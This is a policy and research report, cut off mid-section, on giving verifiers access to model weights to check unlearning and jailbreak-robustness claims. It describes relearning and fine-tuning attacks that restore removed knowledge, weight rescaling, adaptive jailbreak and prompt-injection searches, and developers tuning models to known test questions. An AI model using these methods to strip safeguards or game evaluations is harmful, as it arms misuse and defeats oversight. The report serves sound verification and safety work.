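# Mandated access to model weights for checking developers' unlearning and robustness claims

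## What are developers claiming, and why can outsiders not check it?

Mandated access to model weights is a legal requirement that a developer, the company that built an AI model, give an outside party access to the model's weights to test the company's safety claims. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. The outside party, or verifier, may be a regulator, a government safety institute or an accredited researcher, but the general public gets no access. The European Commission has held a power of this kind since August 2026 under the EU's AI Act, but outside testing of leading models still mostly happens by agreement with the developer.

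The demand for such access comes from two kinds of claim that developers make. An unlearning claim is that a model lacks some specified knowledge or ability because the developer removed it or kept it out of the training. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, made one in October 2026 when it announced its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot said it had removed cyber-related data from the text the model learned from, and from the practice tasks it later trained on by trial and reward, while keeping general coding skills. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures. The reduction was fairly modest, since K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor.

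A robustness claim states that a model's safeguards hold against a given kind and amount of attack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, contains a well-documented example. Anthropic invited outsiders, through the bug-bounty platform HackerOne, to get past the filters around Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that draws detailed answers to a whole set of forbidden questions. The set here was ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Anthropic concluded that the filters defended against such jailbreaks over an estimated 4,720 hours of attack, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. It derived the estimate from usage logs and calibrated it on the hours that participants reported, and it acknowledges that this calibration may have made the estimate too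 high.

Outsiders cannot easily repeat either measurement. Moonshot's comparison depends on an internal test and on an unfiltered version of the model. A follow-up to Anthropic's study, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), counts an attack as successful if the answer scores at least half as high as that of a model without safeguards, and the public does not have such a model.

### What is in the weights and what is around them

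A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, a long first phase in which it learns to predict the text of a very large corpus. The developer then trains it further to behave as an assistant. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small amount of data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) distinguishes several points in this process where a developer can keep dangerous abilities from users.

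The method applied earliest is data filtering, which removes material from the corpus before the model is trained on it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter that uses a series of fixed rules and machine-learning classifiers to find and discard documents that serve as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. By the paper's standard, filtering succeeds if a model trained on the filtered data shows significantly less of the proxy knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data, and about the same general knowledge.

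Unlearning in the narrow sense comes later, when the developer takes a model that already has the knowledge and trains it again, directly against its internal representations of that knowledge. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests, usually by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer, and is not meant to delete what the model knows. Input and output filters are separate AI systems, called classifiers, that check what goes into and comes out of the model and block what looks dangerous. They don't change the model, so its weights can still hold everything the filters block, even when the filters work perfectly. Only a developer who keeps the model on its own servers and lets customers reach it through an interface (an API) can rely on these filters.

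An unlearning claim is a claim about the weights, so it should hold even after someone copies the model, removes every filter and starts to fine-tune it. Records of the training data are only partial evidence, because, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* recounts, early language models sometimes picked up knowledge that seemed to be absent from their data. Testing the claim directly requires the model itself. In a relearning test, for instance, the verifier fine-tunes the model on limited data to see how much of the missing ability returns.

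Many robustness claims concern a whole deployed system rather than the weights alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights. Fable is available to everyone and has extra safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic judges that the underlying model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, so it is not claiming that the knowledge has been removed. Its statement that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1 applies to the model together with its safeguards.

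That system has many parts. Anthropic's account of the cyber safeguards on the earlier Fable 5 lists access controls, safety training and offline monitoring alongside the classifiers. An Anthropic risk report adds a bug bounty, rapid response to new attacks and the security of the weights themselves. Weight security supports the other safeguards, because someone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers. The word "critical" refers to the top band of a five-band severity scale that Anthropic drafted, in which each band is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A developer could therefore find a jailbreak in the second-highest band and still truthfully report that it had found no critical one.

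Some robustness claims do depend on the weights. The effects of refusal training are stored in them, and the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, cannot rely on input and output filters because users can run the model without them. *Deep Ignorance* presents filtering the training data as a "tamper-resistant" safeguard for open-weight models, where tampering includes fine-tuning by anyone who has downloaded the model.

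Other statements are too vague to test with any amount of access. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and personal data out of the pretraining corpus, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work. The system card for Fable and Mythos mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". Neither passage names a dangerous ability that the model should lack. Most frontier developers do some basic data filtering, so there are probably many models with no unlearning claim precise enough to test.

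### Levels of access

How thoroughly an outsider can check a precise claim depends on what access the developer gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) takes the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and adds "outside-the-box" for information about how the developer built and deployed the model.

| Access | What the tester gets | Example of use |
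|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs, reads outputs | Writing jailbreak prompts by hand |
| Grey-box | The same, plus some internal signals, such as the probability of each possible next word | Using those probabilities to steer an automated search for prompts that work |
| White-box | Weights and internal activations, with the ability to fine-tune | Fine-tuning the model to bring out a dormant ability |
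| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, results of internal tests | Searching the training data for material the developer says it removed |

The participants who attacked Anthropic's newer classifiers had black-box access through an API. That is a reasonable starting point for testing a claim about the deployed product, since most attackers have no more access than that.

Querying a model from outside is a poor way to check an unlearning claim. A refusal can mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that it has learned to decline, or that a filter blocked the answer. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box testers cannot study the filters apart from the rest of the system. They add that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule out failures without further assumptions. A developer who knows the test questions can also adjust the model's behaviour on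 those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

White-box access lets a tester compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the model's behaviour. This makes the search for a successful attack far more efficient than trial and error. The tester can also look for traces of a concept in the model's internal activations. Finding none would be stronger evidence of missing knowledge than any number of refusals, although Casper and colleagues admit that the methods are imperfect. The tester can also fine-tune the model, which matters most for checking unlearning claims. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training.

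In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google's argument has some merit for checking how a finished product behaves in use, but it is much weaker for checking what a model could do after someone alters it, because ordinary queries do not alter the model.

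Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" access for an arrangement between grey-box and white-box. The tester can run any necessary procedure, including fine-tuning, on the developer's machines but never receives a copy of the weights. According to their table of techniques, this allows every test of the model that full white-box access allows. Testers can therefore have "access to weights" without possessing them, which matters a good deal to the argument about theft.

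### Why developers keep the weights

Developers' most prominent reason for withholding weights is the risk of misuse. Moonshot, which does publish weights, said it aims not to release any that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Publication is also hard to undo. Once the files have spread, AsiaOne notes, the original developer is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has warned that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted by The Decoder. Developers also worry about theft and copying. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, treats the unauthorised training of rival models on its own models' outputs as a matter of safety and national security. A company that worries about leaking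 ability through outputs will worry more about the weights, which contain all of it. A leak from an audit could also expose trade secrets, including methods that competitors would like to have.

These are serious reasons against publishing the weights of a dangerous model. They are weaker reasons against showing the weights to one verifier under controlled conditions, where the risk depends on how good the controls are. Secrecy also happens to benefit the developer, because nobody can contradict its safety claims.

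### Four ways to check a claim

For most claims, outsiders have little to go on except the developer's own report. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise reports jailbreak tests in its robustness chapter. Developers know their own models best, and they do publish unwelcome results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's disclosure that it changed both models' refusal boundaries after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks get worse. But because the same company picks the test, runs it and decides what to publish, a reader cannot tell a candid report from a selective one.

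Some developers agree to let outsiders test their models. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. Anthropic lets external evaluators test versions of its models with and without the training that makes them harmless. This is more access than Casper and colleagues found at the start of 2024, when publicly known voluntary audits involved black-box access and a few documents. The developer still decides whether to invite anyone, whom to invite and what to show them.

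Public release removes that discretion. *Deep Ignorance* was released with its models and data, so any researcher can try to restore the missing knowledge. Moonshot announced that it would also release Kimi K3.1 Pro, and promised the weights by November 4. On October 26, two days after the announcement, Maier (2026) observed in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside Moonshot could check its numbers until the weights were out. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware for a model of about three trillion parameters can fine-tune it. But if outsiders then discover that a little fine-tuning restores a dangerous ability, attackers may already have copies. This makes public release a reckless way to check claims about dangerous models, though it works well for research models.

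Mandated access is meant to let a verifier run the tests that public release would allow while keeping the weights out of circulation. A developer that expects a bad result cannot refuse, and the obligation covers companies that would never have volunteered. The verifier could also test a model before its release, when a failed claim can still change the decision to release it.

How much this adds depends on what the law lets the verifier ask for. Moonshot's figure of 81.0 per cent is informative only when compared with the unfiltered version's 90.5 per cent, and publishing K3.1 Pro's weights would not give the verifier that unfiltered version. Casper and colleagues list the old weights, the new weights and the fine-tuning data among the things an auditor needs to judge whether a fix has worked. With only the final weights, a verifier could measure what a model can do now but would still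 have to rely on the developer's claim about how much the filtering or unlearning had changed.

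## How is an unlearning claim tested by someone who has the weights?

An unlearned model may fail to answer a question because the knowledge is gone from its weights, or because later training keeps the model from using knowledge that is still there. Someone who can change the weights can restore suppressed knowledge with little effort.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives an exact definition of removal, using the example of the World Health Organization's founding in 1948. If the right answer had been 1949, the model would have learned that instead. Unlearning has fully removed the fact if the weights after unlearning would be the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. Formally, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the correct answer, θ is the weights after the original training, U is the unlearning procedure, and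 I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Testers have to estimate how well unlearning has worked from the model's behaviour, and behaviour seen through an API is a poor guide. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested a model treated with Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), a method that aims to make unlearning survive fine-tuning. The model scored about 25 per cent on a four-choice biology exam, no better than guessing. When they put the same questions in the model's ordinary chat format and read its whole answers, it scored above 45 per cent. The next version of the model no longer had this weakness, so a tester who could only ask it questions might well have passed it, but fine-tuning still brought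 much of its knowledge back.

Testers fine-tune the model and see what knowledge comes back, because neither asking it more questions nor looking inside it without changing it is conclusive. Nobody can try every prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are far more strings of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) than particles in the known universe. Deeb and Roger note that simple classifiers trained on the internal activations of some unlearned models fail to find the supposedly removed knowledge, although jailbreaks can still extract it.

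### The relearning test in order

The verifier first establishes which knowledge the developer says is missing, from which version of the model, and how much further training the removal should withstand. Qi and colleagues compare this with how safes are rated. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A claim that a model has "unlearned" something is much harder to test if it specifies no such limits.

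Next, the tester chooses exam questions and holds them back from the training that follows. Deeb and Roger took sets of questions about unrelated facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and divided each set at random into five groups of 157. The developer's unlearning method covers all five groups. The tester then fine-tunes the model on four of them (628 questions) and keeps the fifth as the exam.

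A model can score well on a flawed multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. The usual test in this field is *WMDP*, a public set of multiple-choice questions that serves as a fairly harmless proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. *Deep Ignorance* reports that always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the biology section of *WMDP*. The paper therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone. It also used a second format in which the model judges each possible answer without seeing the others.

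The verifier then fine-tunes the unlearned model on related material that does not contain the exam answers. If unlearning only suppressed the model's answers on a whole subject, training it on some facts should restore its answers about the others too. The exam facts are independent of the training facts, so the model cannot infer them from the fine-tuning material. Deeb and Roger tried several training settings and kept the best result, as an attacker would.

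Finally, the verifier repeats the exam, then applies the same fine-tuning and exam to a control model that never had the knowledge. Any gain in the control's score comes from the new material or from practice with the question format.

The figures in this example are invented. Guessing on the exam would give 25 per cent.

| Model (invented figures) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
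|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | – | – |
| Unlearned | 28% | 62% | 34 points |
| Control, never had the knowledge | 28% | 40% | 12 points |

Unlearning lowered the model's score by 42 points, and fine-tuning restored 34 of them, or 81 per cent. The control gained 12 points from the same training, so about 12 of the 34 points probably reflect new learning. The other 22 or so suggest knowledge that had stayed in the weights, roughly half of what the developer said it had removed. Without the control, the unlearning would have looked like an almost complete failure.

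The subtraction gives only an estimate, because the unlearned model and the control may not learn equally well from the new material. The exam also needs enough questions to keep the margin of error small. Deeb and Roger used 157 questions and two runs, and put the margin of error on a score at 5.5 points or less. A difference of 22 points is well outside that margin, but a difference of 5 could be due to chance.

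Papers also calculate recovery in different ways. Deeb and Roger divide the unlearned model's final score by the original model's score after the same fine-tuning. If the original model in the example stayed at 70 per cent, their formula would give a recovery rate of 89 per cent rather than 81. A model that was guessing would have a recovery rate of 36 per cent, so readers need to know the formula to interpret the result.

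### Unlearning after training

Deeb and Roger applied their test to three unlearning methods, mainly on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters (individual weights). They looked at versions that had lost no more than 5 per cent of their accuracy on other subjects. For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method, which means the methods had hidden most of the information rather than removed it.

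The control was a set of random names paired with random birth dates, which a model could not infer or have learned from other data. A model not previously trained on the list was fine-tuned on some of the birthdays and scored at most 31.2 per cent on the rest. This was not far above guessing, so the fine-tuning gave the model very little information about the held-out birthdays.

Che and colleagues ran a broader comparison in 2025. They used eight methods to remove biological knowledge from the same kind of Llama model, saved versions at several stages, and tested 65 models with 11 attacks. Five of the attacks changed only the prompt, and the other six changed the weights or internal activations. The table gives the best version from four of the methods. The last column shows how well the model writes long answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

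| Model | WMDP biology score | After best prompt attack | After best attack on weights or activations | Long-answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Representation misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Erasure of language memory (ELM) | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting (RR) | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

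Representation rerouting held up well against prompt attacks, which gained two points, but altering the model's weights gained forty. For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack. It also matched or beat a separate set of prompt attacks, which the UK AI Security Institute had kept private, for 60 of the models.

The fine-tuning in this study used biology papers and did not separate practice facts from exam facts as strictly as Deeb and Roger did, so some of the recovery could in principle be new learning. But the attacks used at most 16 steps (updates to the weights) and 128 examples. A single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, and one update probably did not teach the models that much biology.

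The long-answer score for TAR, the apparent exception in the table, shows that the treatment had badly damaged the model. TAR's resistance also looks unreliable. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced the method, called it the first to prove robust under the authors' testing. Qi and colleagues reran three of the original attacks five times each, with the same code but different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. The best run of each attack raised the model's score on the WMDP biology exam from about 25 per cent to more than 60 per cent, close to its score before unlearning. Small changes to the training software or schedule made the attacks succeed more consistently.

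They found the same fragility in RepNoise, a method that tries to turn a model's internal representations of harmful material into noise. The original tests of RepNoise had kept the training data in a fixed order, and shuffling it let some attacks succeed. The random seed can also affect comparisons between methods. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) attacked RepNoise three times, changing only the seed, and reported harmfulness scores of 15.74, 44.35 and 36.91. RepNoise beat the paper's own method only in the first run, so a verifier who ran the test once could have ranked the two methods in the wrong order.

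Other results from 2026 give little reason to trust unlearning after training. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that models treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on a modest budget, and those treated with an adaptive version regained 30. *BLADE* (2026) reported that relearning also weakened its own new unlearning method. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) showed some progress, finding that its method reduced the accuracy regained in Deeb and Roger's test. It compared models with almost the same score before the attack, which matters because a model that starts lower has more to regain.

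### Filtering before training

Filtering knowledge out of the training data has held up better than trying to remove it later. *Deep Ignorance* tested its filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models by fine-tuning them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. They resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. They also still lacked the knowledge after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly defeated circuit breaking. Circuit breaking, called rerouting in the table above, is a safeguard that scrambles the model's processing of dangerous topics.

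Filtering leaves a different weakness, because the filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer if the prompt included one. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with such a passage. A developer could therefore truthfully claim that certain knowledge is absent from a model's weights, even though the model would still be useful to someone with the right documents. The models were also fairly weak for their size, and *Deep Ignorance* trained them only until they passed 50 per cent on the standard biology exam.

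Later work suggests that filtering training data has more effect on larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* removed medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. It reports a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in that subject for its largest models. Other experiments suggest that restoring the knowledge takes much less compute than this figure might imply.

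Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured that price directly. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, and at regular intervals during pretraining they also trained the model to get worse at predicting some of the removed text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At about one billion parameters, the results were:

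| Method | Tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Document filtering alone | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

The most promising of these results is for suppression during pretraining. Relearning took about 20 times as much training as it did after filtering alone, general ability suffered little, and the advantage grew with model size. But the 2.09 million tokens used for relearning are only about 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data. The advantage was also smaller on medical exam questions, where by the end of a longer attack the suppressed model scored at least as well as the token-filtered one.

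The catch-up figure for document filtering, 0.10 million tokens, is thousands of times smaller than the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The models differ in size, and the two studies used different criteria for catching up. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until a model could predict medical prose as well as its unfiltered counterpart, which is probably easier than answering exam questions about the content. A verifier who reports a token count therefore also has to report what the model could do after training on that many tokens.

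Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, measured how many dollars it costs to undo data filtering. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of text, and developers usually release their weights. The researchers left viral proteins out of the training data for models of up to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins, and the effect grew with model size. Fine-tuning on the missing protein families then restored the lost performance. This cost more for larger models, but no more than about 80 dollars of computing time even for the largest.

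They also estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than 100 dollars if the attacker already had suitable data. The data could be the expensive part. *Deep Ignorance* notes that making the WMDP datasets and exams cost more than 200,000 dollars, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless proxy. Filtering may therefore do more to stop people who lack expertise than people who lack money for computers.

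The most serious challenge to the filtering results came from *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026). The paper uses the fact that very different weights can produce exactly the same model behaviour. A language model multiplies two sets of numbers together at one point in its calculations. Doubling one set and halving the other leaves every answer unchanged but changes how far each step of fine-tuning moves the model. Anyone with the weights can make such a change in moments, without any training.

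Rosati and colleagues applied this kind of rescaling to the models from *Deep Ignorance* and then trained them on WMDP questions for 293 steps. Without rescaling, the filtered model reached 58.5 per cent on the training questions and the unfiltered model reached 68.9 per cent. With rescaling, the filtered model reached 69.3 per cent. A different rescaling made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. They conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once rescaling is taken into account.

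That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. On held-out questions, which are the better measure of knowledge, the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0 per cent and the ordinary unfiltered one 60.0. With three runs each, that gap could be noise, but the result does not show that the two models are equal. The attack also ran for far fewer steps than the 10,000 in *Deep Ignorance*. Rosati and colleagues limit the finding to these runs and this budget, and accept that filtering can still be useful. Before fine-tuning, a verifier should try rescalings that need little compute, because an attacker can try them too.

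### How much fine-tuning is fair?

A test with very few training steps may miss knowledge that a determined attacker would recover, while one with an enormous number amounts to training a new model. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. Somebody who can run 100 steps already has the computers, code and skill to run thousands more. A test of a few dozen steps is therefore a poor model of an attacker, but it is useful for checking whether the knowledge was removed, because knowledge that returns that quickly was almost certainly there already.

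One way to avoid this choice is to report results throughout the attack. *TamperTest* tracks a model's behaviour throughout fine-tuning, rather than only at the start and end, and summarises it in a single score. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a standard set of attacks and measures both how harmful the altered model is and how useful it remains. Plotting recovery against the attacker's effort would give a regulator more information than a pass or fail at one arbitrary point, but the regulator would still have to decide how much effort is enough.

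A verifier has to test whether the model is still useful, because a broken model relearns badly. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* found that some models that seemed to resist relearning had collapsed and no longer worked properly on anything. A verifier who tests only the forbidden subject would miss this collapse, and a developer should get no credit for resistance that comes from it.

### Which material should the verifier use?

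Training on the forgotten text itself, as *BLADE* does, is the harshest test but the hardest to interpret, since the text contains what the model is supposed to have lost. Training on related facts that don't reveal the exam answers avoids most of this problem, and training on harmless or unrelated text avoids almost all of it. Qi and colleagues found that 100 harmless examples largely restored a RepNoise model's willingness to answer harmful questions. The knowledge missing from a TAR model also largely returned after training on biology texts whose content its developers had meant it to keep. Qi and colleagues argue that data containing nothing about a subject should not restore a model's knowledge of it.

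If training on harmless text restores nothing, that does not prove the information was removed, because the verifier may have picked weak material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared training text that resembled the forgotten documents in sentence structure with text that resembled the exam questions. Text that resembled the documents restored the missing information almost completely in about 24 steps, while text that resembled the questions had a much weaker effect. A verifier who has the weights but has not seen the documents the developer used for unlearning may therefore choose the wrong text and report too little recovery. Access to those documents would make the test considerably stronger.

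### When does recovery only show that a model can be taught?

A capable model can learn almost anything from enough good material, so a developer whose model fails a relearning test can object that the verifier taught it the subject. The best answer to this objection is a control model, ideally the same model retrained from scratch without the disputed data. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) uses such a comparison. It slightly alters examples that a model should have forgotten, then divides the unlearned model's chance of classifying them correctly by the retrained model's chance. A ratio above 1 suggests that knowledge remains. However, retraining a frontier model just to obtain a control would be prohibitively expensive.

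Invented facts, like the random birthdays, are an easy control to create, but they may make unlearning look more effective than it is. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied three unlearning methods, two of the methods had recovery rates below 35 per cent. The same methods had failed badly on facts from pretraining. Knowledge that a model has learned recently and superficially may be easier to erase.

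Speed of relearning is an especially unreliable measure of whether knowledge has been removed. Rosati and colleagues taught a small language model a task, erased its ability and counted the steps needed to restore it. The erased model took 252 steps on average, while a control that had never learned the task took 75. If slow relearning proved removal, the erased model would have to know less about the task than a model that had never been taught it. In one run, rescaling the weights cut the erased model's recovery from 280 steps to 25. The comparison is imperfect because the control was worse at other tasks, but it shows that an obstacle to training can look like missing knowledge.

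Fast recovery can also wrongly suggest that a model retained the knowledge. Rosati and colleagues construct a very simple model that contains no information about the right answers but still learns the task in one step, because its inputs already make the task easy. This objection is strong for general skills but weak for arbitrary facts, such as a person's randomly chosen date of birth, because a model can't work them out from general ability. If a model recovers many held-out facts of this kind and a control does not, the facts must have been in its weights.

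A result that favours the developer is less conclusive. Deeb and Roger warn that their test could miss knowledge if the model hid each fact in a separate way. They tried to create this problem by training a model to hide some birthdays but still give others. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35 per cent, and the test brought it back to 83 per cent. That is reassuring, but the hiding was artificial, and a future method might hide facts better.

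Many commercially important claims are about skills. Deeb and Roger say their design does not cover abilities such as coding, because practice on one part helps with the rest. Moonshot's claim about Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability is of this type. Even a verifier with both the filtered and unfiltered versions could only measure how much training closes the gap between them, which would not clearly separate what the model had kept from what it had learned again.

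Checks that need less computation may help verifiers decide where to focus. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) estimates leftover knowledge from a model's internal representations. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, its estimate tracked how well fine-tuning attacks worked, so it could flag suspicious models early. *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two processors to run four fine-tuning attacks on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is hundreds of times larger, and a careful verifier would need to repeat each attack with several settings and random seeds.

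## Which robustness claims need weight access, and when is less enough?

A relearning test has to change the weights, because an unlearning claim is about what they contain. Robustness claims are more varied. A developer may claim that a model's refusals survive fine-tuning, that they survive hostile prompts, or that a whole product, including its filters and account bans, stops attackers. Testing a claim about fine-tuning requires some way to alter the weights. For claims about prompts and products, a version of the model without safeguards, a large query allowance and enough time are often more useful to a verifier than access to the weights.

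### The model under fine-tuning

Claims about robustness to fine-tuning mostly concern open-weight models. Che and colleagues point out that they also matter for models that customers can fine-tune through an API or whose weights might leak. Developers have sometimes neglected to test for fine-tuning attacks even when they were about to publish the weights. For example, Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release included no such attacks.

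*TamperBench* shows how much freedom a tester needs. It tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks on their weights or internal activations, trying 40 combinations of settings for each attack. It kept the combination that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a general exam by more than 10 per cent. After its most effective attack, every model scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. The 21 included five versions of a Llama 3 model that other researchers had hardened with published defences.

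Testing nine attacks with 40 settings each takes 360 trials per model. A verifier who could run only one standard fine-tuning recipe might easily miss the setting that works. Defenders' own figures are a poor guide to how much training a defence can resist. *TamperBench* cites a review which found that studies of new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while the best defences lasted several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them.

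The claim also has to state the amount of fine-tuning in full, because two attacks with the same number of steps can involve very different amounts of training. *Deep Ignorance* compared its attacks with those in earlier work by the number of different examples, the number of steps, and the number of steps multiplied by the batch size (the number of examples the model processes in each step).

### The model under hostile prompts

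A claim that the model itself resists hostile prompts is about behaviour, so a verifier can test it by sending prompts. The developer first has to switch off the input and output filters, because otherwise the verifier can't tell whether the model or a filter blocked a request.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material a model reads for its user, such as an email). Most of the original studies had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Such evaluations typically replay a fixed list of known attacks or run general attack software that nobody has adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used far more computing power. They succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

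Two of the defences mark the trusted part of a prompt or repeat it. As few as 1 per cent of the attacks on a standard list got past them, but an automated search for new attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both. A verifier who only replays known attacks will therefore pass defences that an attacker could break by searching for new ones.

The strongest attacks did not need the weights. Against another defence, which adds an optimised instruction to each prompt, an attack that used gradients succeeded 96 per cent of the time, and one in which a second language model learned by trial and error succeeded 98 per cent. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable and generally recommend working on the text directly. This weakens one of Casper and colleagues' arguments for white-box access, at least for attacks by prompt.

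Che and colleagues offer a different reason for wanting the weights. No verifier can try every prompt, so a better attack may always exist. Engineers handle a similar uncertainty by designing buildings for loads several times greater than they expect, and fine-tuning could serve as a similar overload test for a model. In the experiments on unlearned models, fine-tuning nearly always did at least as well as the best prompt attack, and models that were easy to break by fine-tuning also tended to be vulnerable to prompts. A model whose safeguards survived fine-tuning would probably survive prompts that nobody has invented yet.

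Almost no model passes a fine-tuning test. Every model in *TamperBench* failed, though some may have refusals that hold up reasonably well against prompts. Fine-tuning may help a verifier rank models by how fragile they are, but a failure does not refute a claim that was only about prompts.

### The deployed system

To test a claim about a whole product, the verifier needs the product as customers receive it, plus several things customers do not get, including a version of the model without safeguards. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) recommends letting testers query a "helpful-only" model, which has no trained refusals, and switch off the classifiers. Comparing this model with the product gives an estimate of how much the safeguards achieve. The helpful-only model also gives the tester a standard for scoring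 attacks, as in Anthropic's follow-up study of its classifiers.

Filter scores are useful for a similar reason. A classifier typically scores each exchange and blocks it above some threshold, but customers see only the block. A verifier who sees the score can tell whether the filter caught an attack by a wide or narrow margin, and an automated search can use the score as feedback. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators with this kind of access also learn where the classifiers are weak, and that this knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. A malicious evaluator could also use the helpful-only model for a real cyberattack.

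A verifier who sends thousands of hostile prompts looks like an attacker, and a ban would end the test early. Exempting the verifier from bans lets it find out what the model and its filters would allow. But if the developer counts bans among its defences, results from an exempt account will make the product look weaker than it is. The verifier then also needs ordinary accounts that the developer's monitoring staff do not know about, and has to record how far each one gets before the developer closes it. Rate limits can also leave the verifier with too few results to be statistically meaningful.

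Testers need more time as safeguards improve. The UK AI Security Institute's testers found a universal jailbreak in minutes in one generation of models but needed several hours in a later one, about 40 times as long, according to the British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass. Anthropic's estimate for its own classifiers is 4,720 hours of attack, or 118 working weeks for one person. A team would need about 30 full-time attackers to put in that many hours in 20 working days. The Institute and Apollo Research each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Charnock and colleagues note.

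Developers also update their products often, so a verifier needs continued access to the version it tested. Otherwise nobody can repeat the test after an update.

### What internal access adds

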